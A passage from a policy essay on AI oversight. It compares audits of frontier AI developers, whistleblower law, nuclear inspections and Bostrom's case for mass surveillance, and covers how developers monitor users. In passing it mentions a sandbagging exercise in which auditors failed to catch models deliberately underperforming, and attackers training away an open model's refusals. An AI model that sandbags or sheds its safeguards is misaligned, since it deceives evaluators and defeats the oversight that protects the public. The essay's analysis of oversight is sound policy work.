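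New York is relying more on the state's own experts. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that a new state office will oversee large developers, and a research centre at Binghamton University will evaluate advanced AI systems and help the office review developers' safety frameworks. The centre has $55 million in donations and capital. It could say whether a framework is too weak, a judgement the Illinois auditor doesn't have to make. Its usefulness will depend on whether developers give it more than their public documents.

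Congress has not passed a comparable law. The FRONTIER Act was still a bill in late November 2026. Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* describes several bipartisan proposals, none of which had become law, that together would require independent audits, incident reports, tests before deployment and ways to shut down a dangerous system. The Illinois agency can let developers follow a future federal rule instead of the state's if the federal rule includes audits that are at least substantially equivalent.

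### The White House accord

The federal government has a voluntary pledge instead. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. As CBS News' *With new Democratic Congress incoming, Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal* summarises it, the companies agreed to:

- set up internal teams to monitor what their models can do and oversee them
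- use independent external audits
- have a committee of the board oversee both the internal and the external reports

The pledge about boards could be a real improvement, since few developers had described such a committee in their safety frameworks. But the accord is not binding, so a company that ignores it risks embarrassment rather than a penalty. Until someone names a standard, an "audit" could also mean anything from a full examination of a company's safety practices to an accountant's confirmation that a committee had met.

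OpenAI has linked its November agreements with four outside assessors to the accord. Anthropic embedded METR in the company in October, but had promised to do so before the accord existed. Both arrangements may reveal more than a routine audit, but neither is strictly an audit, because the evaluators investigate questions about risk and don't certify compliance with a stated standard. Among the other signatories (Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI), Charnock and colleagues mention only general support for embedded evaluators from xAI's Elon Musk.

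### Employees who report dangers

An auditor may not ask about a problem that an engineer already knows exists. California's SB 53 protects employees who report such problems if their job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for reporting what they have reasonable cause to believe is a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate.

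If an employee sues and shows that their report contributed to their dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. The court can award legal fees to an employee who wins. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. These rules would help an engineer who sees a serious danger and knows where to report it more than one who only has a suspicion.

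The law might not have helped the three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October. It does not list conversations with METR or Redwood Research as protected reports, and a proposal about how to design future models may not describe a specific and substantial danger. It would more easily cover concerns that the researchers raised with their managers. OpenAI denies that it dismissed anyone for raising concerns.

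The Illinois act copies most of this and adds the state's emergency management agency to the list, but it surprisingly leaves out the auditor. An employee who tells the auditor that a monitor was off for a week might still be protected by the state's general whistleblower law, which the act also amends, but a frightened engineer would probably want clearer protection. Adding the auditor to the list would be a simple improvement.

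Connecticut has also adopted whistleblower protections and rules on internal reporting, according to Tam. Since August 2026, the EU's general whistleblower directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. It covers reports to the authorities by many kinds of workers, not only those who manage catastrophic risks.

### What financial auditing has learned

Brundage and colleagues want private auditors partly because they doubt that governments alone have the expertise and speed to do the work. They point out that companies already show confidential records to financial auditors. But financial auditing is the best-known example of the problems that can arise when a company chooses and pays its own auditor.

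In 2000, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed the next year, after it emerged that accounts Andersen had approved hid large debts. A single scandal can't show how often fees influence auditors, and the wider evidence is mixed. *Do Companies Successfully Engage in Opinion-Shopping?* (Lennox, 2000) estimated that British companies would have received unfavourable reports more often if they had made the opposite choice about whether to change auditors. But *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam, 2002) found no sign that American auditors who earned more from other services were less willing to warn that a client might fail. Auditors also have reasons to resist pressure from clients, because they have reputations to protect and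 investors can sue them.

After Enron, Congress barred auditors from selling many other services to the public companies they audit. It also made each company's audit committee responsible for hiring the auditor, required lead partners to rotate, and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect auditors. The Board's inspectors found in 2023 that auditors lacked enough evidence for their opinions in about 46% of the audits they reviewed. Inspectors tend to pick risky audits, so the overall rate is probably lower, and a badly supported opinion can still be correct. Even so, two decades of supervision have not made weak audits rare, though financial auditing has far more settled standards than AI safety.

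The best evidence for a remedy comes from pollution audits. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, describes a two-year experiment with industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Each plant normally chose and paid its own auditor, and auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and sent others to repeat some of their measurements. These auditors later earned bonuses for accuracy. They were about 80% less likely to report a plant falsely as compliant, and the plants cut their pollution. Because the researchers made all these changes together, it is hard to tell which mattered most. Emissions are also easier to recheck than the quality of a company's safety decisions.

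Brundage and colleagues propose several of the same remedies for AI: standard contracts that stop developers from shopping for a lenient auditor, cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation. California's register is a small step toward such oversight, while Illinois has no body that approves or inspects auditors.

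Illinois already has a way to make auditors less dependent on the developers they audit. The act charges large developers a share of the cost of running it, and an amendment could use the same charge to pay auditors whom the state assigns at random. Developers would object that an auditor chosen this way might lack the skill to judge their models or might leak secrets. With so few qualified firms, the state would probably have to draw from a short approved list. But the developer would no longer choose its auditor, and an auditor who wrote a harsh report would have less reason to fear losing next year's fee.

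## How inspecting developers differs from surveilling the public

The audits and evaluations described so far examine companies. A government worried about dangerous AI could also watch the people who use it. Politicians may call both policies "oversight", but the two place very different burdens on the public and differ in how often they lead to false accusations.

### Bostrom's case for watching everyone

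In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

Bostrom's main example is an imaginary history of the atomic bomb. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have caused a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. Governments couldn't have removed glass and metal from the economy, and they couldn't have kept the method secret for long, because other physicists would have rediscovered it. Harsh penalties would have deterred most people, but not the few who would destroy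 civilisation even if they suffered badly for it. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this group, which would be over 8,000 people in a population of eight billion.

Bostrom considers milder remedies and finds them too weak for this case. He suggests that halving the number of potential destroyers, for example, might reduce the risk by only 5% or 10%. It would help only if the number needed to cause a catastrophe fell between the new total and the old one. Our uncertainty about that number might span three to six powers of ten, and halving covers only about 0.3 of one power of ten, or roughly 5% to 10% of that span.

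He concludes that a state might have to monitor its citizens closely enough to stop anyone who starts preparing an attack. As an example, he imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag" (the Orwellian name is deliberate) around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. AI classifies what the wearer is doing and sends suspicious scenes to a "freedom officer", who can ask for an explanation or dispatch the police or a drone. People may take the tag off only in places with enough other sensors.

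Bostrom calculates that monitoring the whole world would take less than 1% of world GDP if the system cost about $140 per person per year. He suggests it might save money by preventing ordinary crime. But the $140 figure is an illustration, and he doesn't show that the price will fall that far.

Bostrom also warns that the system could protect despots from rebellion, let an intolerant majority impose its views, and make people afraid to say anything unusual. A government might need the system within hours of a dangerous discovery, and so would have to build it in advance. He calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" because a later government would only have to activate it. He leaves open whether the benefits would outweigh these dangers.

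Readers often miss how conditional Bostrom's argument is, as a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* complains. Bostrom leaves open whether a black ball exists, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that none does. Another post on the forum, *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, disputes his premises, arguing that few people want to cause a global catastrophe and that we may not have to assume technology will keep advancing. The first objection is weakened by the fact that Bostrom's argument requires only a few such people. But they would also need enough skill and patience to succeed, and his figure of one in a million is a guess.

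### How nuclear inspections work

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries aren't diverting civilian nuclear material to weapons. Under its standard agreement, each country keeps accounts of its nuclear material, and inspectors compare these with their own measurements. They also use seals and cameras to detect whether anyone has moved material between visits. They then report how much material they can't account for and how precise that figure is. For highly enriched uranium, the agency aims to detect the loss of one "significant quantity", roughly enough for a bomb, within a month (IAEA, 2025).

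The agreement also restricts the inspectors. They normally give at least 24 hours' notice at the most sensitive sites and a week elsewhere, though they can make some routine visits unannounced. A country can object to a particular inspector and send officials to accompany the others, as long as the officials don't delay them. It can take most disputes to arbitration. The agency may ask only for the information it needs, and a country can require the agency to review sensitive designs on site. NNSA's *Comprehensive Safeguards Agreement (CSA) Basics* (2020), a US government summary, lists protecting confidential information among the agency's duties.

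In 2024, the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 checks at over 1,300 sites in 190 countries. In 2023, its inspectors spent more than 14,000 days at such sites, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Nearly all of this work takes place at sites the agency already knows about.

The agency could conclude for only 75 countries that all nuclear material was in peaceful use. For most of the others, it could vouch only for the material they had declared. The five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty accept inspection voluntarily, and only at selected facilities, so the countries with the most dangerous programmes have the most control over what inspectors see. Voluntary oversight of AI developers has a similar weakness, since developers can limit what they disclose.

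Iran shows what happens when a country keeps inspectors out. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that Iran has not let the agency into the bombed nuclear sites since the United States and Israel attacked them in June 2025. The IAEA (2026) describes correspondence in which Iran argued that the attacks and continuing threats had made normal inspections legally untenable. Four Western governments replied in the UK Government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026) that a country can't suspend its obligations under any circumstances. The EEAS's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) notes that the agency could draw no conclusion for 2025 about material at several Iranian facilities.

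Before the attacks, Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, and the agency doesn't know what has happened to it since. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that inspectors visited the Bushehr power plant in September 2026, and that the agency's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council the same month. The inspectors couldn't force their way in, but Iran's refusal had formal consequences. If Anthropic refused METR's evaluators access, no comparable body would have to consider the matter.

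| | Bostrom's freedom tag | IAEA inspections |
|---|---|---|
| Who is watched? | Everyone | Countries and their nuclear facilities |
| On what grounds? | Anyone might be dangerous | The country has accepted inspection under an agreement |
| What notice? | None for a particular check, since monitoring is continuous | Usually a day or a week; some visits unannounced |
| What appeal? | The wearer can explain to an officer; Bostrom describes no appeal | Objections to inspectors, and arbitration of most disputes |
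| What is collected? | Video and audio of daily life | Accounts, measurements, samples and footage of nuclear material |
| What happens to power? | The state gains power over individuals | An international body checks the power of states |

Inspecting an AI developer differs from surveilling the public because the developer is a known company with lawyers and a product that may affect millions of people. It already holds power over the public, and an inspector can check how it uses that power.

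### Why rare attackers are hard to find

Even a very accurate system for surveilling a large population will accuse far more innocent people than guilty ones if the guilty are rare enough.

Suppose a company scans 1.2 billion users for signs that they are planning an attack, and 100 of them are. The scan catches 90% of those 100 and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else.

- Attackers flagged: 100 × 0.9 = 90
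- Innocent people flagged: about 1.2 billion × 0.001 = 1.2 million

The chance that a flagged person is an attacker is therefore 90 / 1,200,090, or about one in 13,000. For even half of the flags to be right, the false alarm rate would have to fall from one in a thousand to about one in 13 million.

The company could have people review every flag. At ten minutes each, 1.2 million reviews would take 200,000 hours, or about 100 full-time employees working for a year, which a large developer could afford. But if the reviewers cleared 99% of the innocent people and never missed an attacker, they would still pass on 12,000 innocent people along with the 90 attackers. Bostrom predicts that after the destruction of a few great cities, the public would probably support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. In this example, the ratio is higher, at about 133 to one, even after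 two rounds of fairly careful checking and without any such disaster to build public support.

The example also assumes a single scan. If the system scanned everyone daily, with an independent 0.1% chance of wrongly flagging each innocent person each time, it would flag about 31% of innocent people at least once in a year. In practice, it would probably flag some people repeatedly, such as crime novelists and security researchers, and others never.

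There are so few developers that an inspector can examine each one without first guessing which is dangerous. Suppose there are 12, and six have a serious fault in their safeguards. If an auditor catches 90% of the faults and wrongly suspects 10% of the sound companies, about nine in ten of the companies it suspects will have a fault, even though its false alarm rate is a hundred times worse than the scanner's. A wrongly suspected company can also respond with records and expert staff, which a frightened user can't easily do. These rates are assumptions too, and the auditors in the UK's sandbagging game did much worse, but with only 12 companies to inspect, even a poor auditor would make nowhere near a million false accusations.

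### Developers that watch their users

Many developers already monitor the public. In August 2025, OpenAI disclosed that when its systems detected a user planning to harm someone else, they sent the conversation to human reviewers. If the reviewers saw an imminent threat of serious physical harm, the company could refer the case to the police. It said it was not referring cases of self-harm, to respect users' privacy.

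The shooting at Tumbler Ridge in British Columbia in February 2026 showed how hard these decisions are. OpenAI had banned the attacker's account in June 2025 after its systems flagged conversations about violence. Staff considered telling the police but decided the case did not meet the company's threshold. After the shooting, OpenAI said it had changed its criteria for referrals. A lower threshold might have helped in this case, but it also means the police will receive more conversations from people who were angry, in despair or writing fiction. To judge the original decision fairly, we would need to know how many similar accounts belonged to people who never hurt anyone.

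Monitoring works better when it can detect an attack itself instead of predicting one from what someone writes. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that it had caught a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state using Claude to attack about 30 organisations. It banned the accounts and notified victims and the authorities. The group's commands were direct evidence of hacking, whereas someone who writes a violent message may not intend to act on it.

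An independent overseer could make this monitoring more accountable by asking the developer how many people it flags, how many of those flags are wrong, who can see the conversations and whether a banned user can appeal. This would let the overseer examine the company's power over its users without watching the users themselves.

Other measures come close to surveillance if a government applies them widely. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report when one trained a large AI model that could be used for cyberattacks. The reporting rule would mostly affect well-funded organisations, but the identity check would also cover someone abroad who rents a small server for a website.

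The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in 2025, would require a way to verify the location of advanced, export-controlled AI chips. One method is for a trusted server to send a chip a message and time the reply. Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives after one millisecond can't be more than 150 km away. This helps officials find smuggled chips without revealing what anyone is computing. Most of these chips are in data centres, so the measure mainly tracks companies. Tracking every personal computer, or reporting what each one was doing, would be a very different policy.

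An audit can also expose private information. Anthropic excludes customer data from METR's access, which protects users but makes it harder to check how its monitors treat them. An auditor could find out what a monitor misses by planting invented conversations, as the FAA's red team planted dummy bombs, without reading any real user's messages. To learn how often the monitor wrongly flags customers, the auditor would probably need to see some real conversations, ideally a small random sample with the names removed. Staff also need protection, since some at OpenAI fear that talking to outsiders will get them into trouble.

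### Learning about users without reading their chats

Anthropic built a system called Clio to study how people use Claude without staff reading individual conversations. Tamkin and colleagues described it in December 2024. Claude first summarises each conversation, leaving out identifying details. Clio then groups similar summaries, and Claude writes a title and description for each group. Clio discards groups with too few people, and Claude checks the remaining descriptions for private information before an analyst sees them. An analyst might learn that many people use Claude to debug websites without learning who they are.

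Clio also helped Anthropic find a network of accounts producing search engine spam. The individual conversations looked harmless, but many accounts were using similar prompts. Anthropic then removed the network's access, which shows that the company can still trace an anonymous pattern to particular accounts. Clio protects people from curious analysts more than from Anthropic itself, which still stores the original conversations for a time. It is also a poor way to find a lone attacker, because it deliberately discards anything that only a few people do.

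Clio is an example of structured transparency, an approach that is meant to let someone learn the answer to an agreed question and nothing else. Trask and colleagues described its five parts in 2020. Two keep the underlying data and the results private, two let people verify that the data and results are genuine, and the last sets rules for who can decide how the information is used.

Suppose a regulator wants to know what share of a developer's referrals to the police were mistaken. The developer and the police could each supply encrypted records to a program that matches them and outputs only that percentage. The regulator would need a way to confirm that neither had left out embarrassing cases. It would also need a rule against repeating the question for smaller and smaller groups, since an answer about a group of one would identify a person.

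Bostrom hopes that similar methods could make even his surveillance system safer, by requiring several independent parties to approve each use. If three parties each had a 10% chance of approving an improper request, and decided independently, all three would approve it only 0.1% of the time. But in a national emergency they might all be under the same pressure, which could make the protection much weaker. Bostrom is unsure how likely such a system is to work in practice.

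### Howard's objection

Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, argued in a 2023 essay, *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, that attempts to control AI models will themselves lead to surveillance and concentrated power. He was responding to proposals to license the most capable models.

Howard compares an AI model to a computer or a pen, a general tool whose maker can't guarantee that nobody will misuse it. A government that wants such a guarantee has to keep people from having the model at all, so it must watch who trains and shares models. A few companies and officials keep full access, and everyone else gets a restricted version. If the models are as powerful as supporters of regulation believe, that small group gains enormous power and can use it to stay ahead. Howard would rather regulate harmful uses and keep the technology widely available.

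This objection is strong against restricting who may have a model, but weaker against inspection, because inspectors don't decide who may have one. The Illinois audit rule covers only the largest developers, so officials have no reason to look at a student's laptop. Inspection can also reduce the imbalance that worries Howard, because the public learns something about what the most powerful companies are doing.

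Part of his objection still holds. Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. If the amount needed fell by a factor of three each year, it would fall by a factor of 3⁶, or 729, in six years. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today, the Illinois threshold, would then take about 1.4 × 10²³. To keep every model of that ability under inspection, legislators would have to lower the threshold and drop the law's revenue test, and inspections would eventually extend to universities, small companies and hobbyists.

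The Trump administration reportedly controlled who could use some new models in 2026, which also supports Howard's fear of concentrated power. But the administration did this without any right to inspect developers.

### Openly released models

Inspection is hardest when anyone can download a model's weights. Users can run the model on private computers, where the developer can't monitor their conversations or cut off their access. They can also train the safeguards away, and the developer can't recall the copies. An evaluator working at the developer's office could see every internal document and still learn nothing about what these users are doing. The best open models are only months behind the leading closed ones at cyber tasks.

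Inspection can therefore do the most good before release. Evaluators should test the model as an attacker might modify it, since an attacker may be able to remove its refusals. In 2025, OpenAI researchers trained one of the company's own open models to be as capable as they could make it in biology and hacking, and concluded that it still fell short of the company's "High" danger level. An outside evaluator with the same access could repeat that work.

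Inspectors could also check what the developer left out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues removed texts about dangerous biology before training small models, and the models still lacked this knowledge after considerable further training on the subject. But they could use dangerous information supplied in a prompt, so filtering the data would be only a partial safeguard.

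After a model is released, governments can still monitor some of the things an attacker would need. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that people wouldn't buy their own synthesis machines. Such companies can check orders for dangerous sequences without reading anyone's conversations. They would also make mistakes, but these would usually mean a delayed parcel and some questions for a scientist. Hacking requires no comparable material that governments could monitor, so the best defence there may be to find and repair weak software in the months before open models catch up.

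These measures would fail against a model that let one person cause mass destruction with ordinary materials, and Bostrom's argument for watching everyone would be strongest in that case. Preventing such a model's release would restrict the public's freedom far less than watching everyone, but every developer able to build one would have to accept inspection, including those in rival countries. Illinois can't arrange that, so it would take an international agreement more like the nuclear one, with a way to respond to a government that shuts inspectors out.
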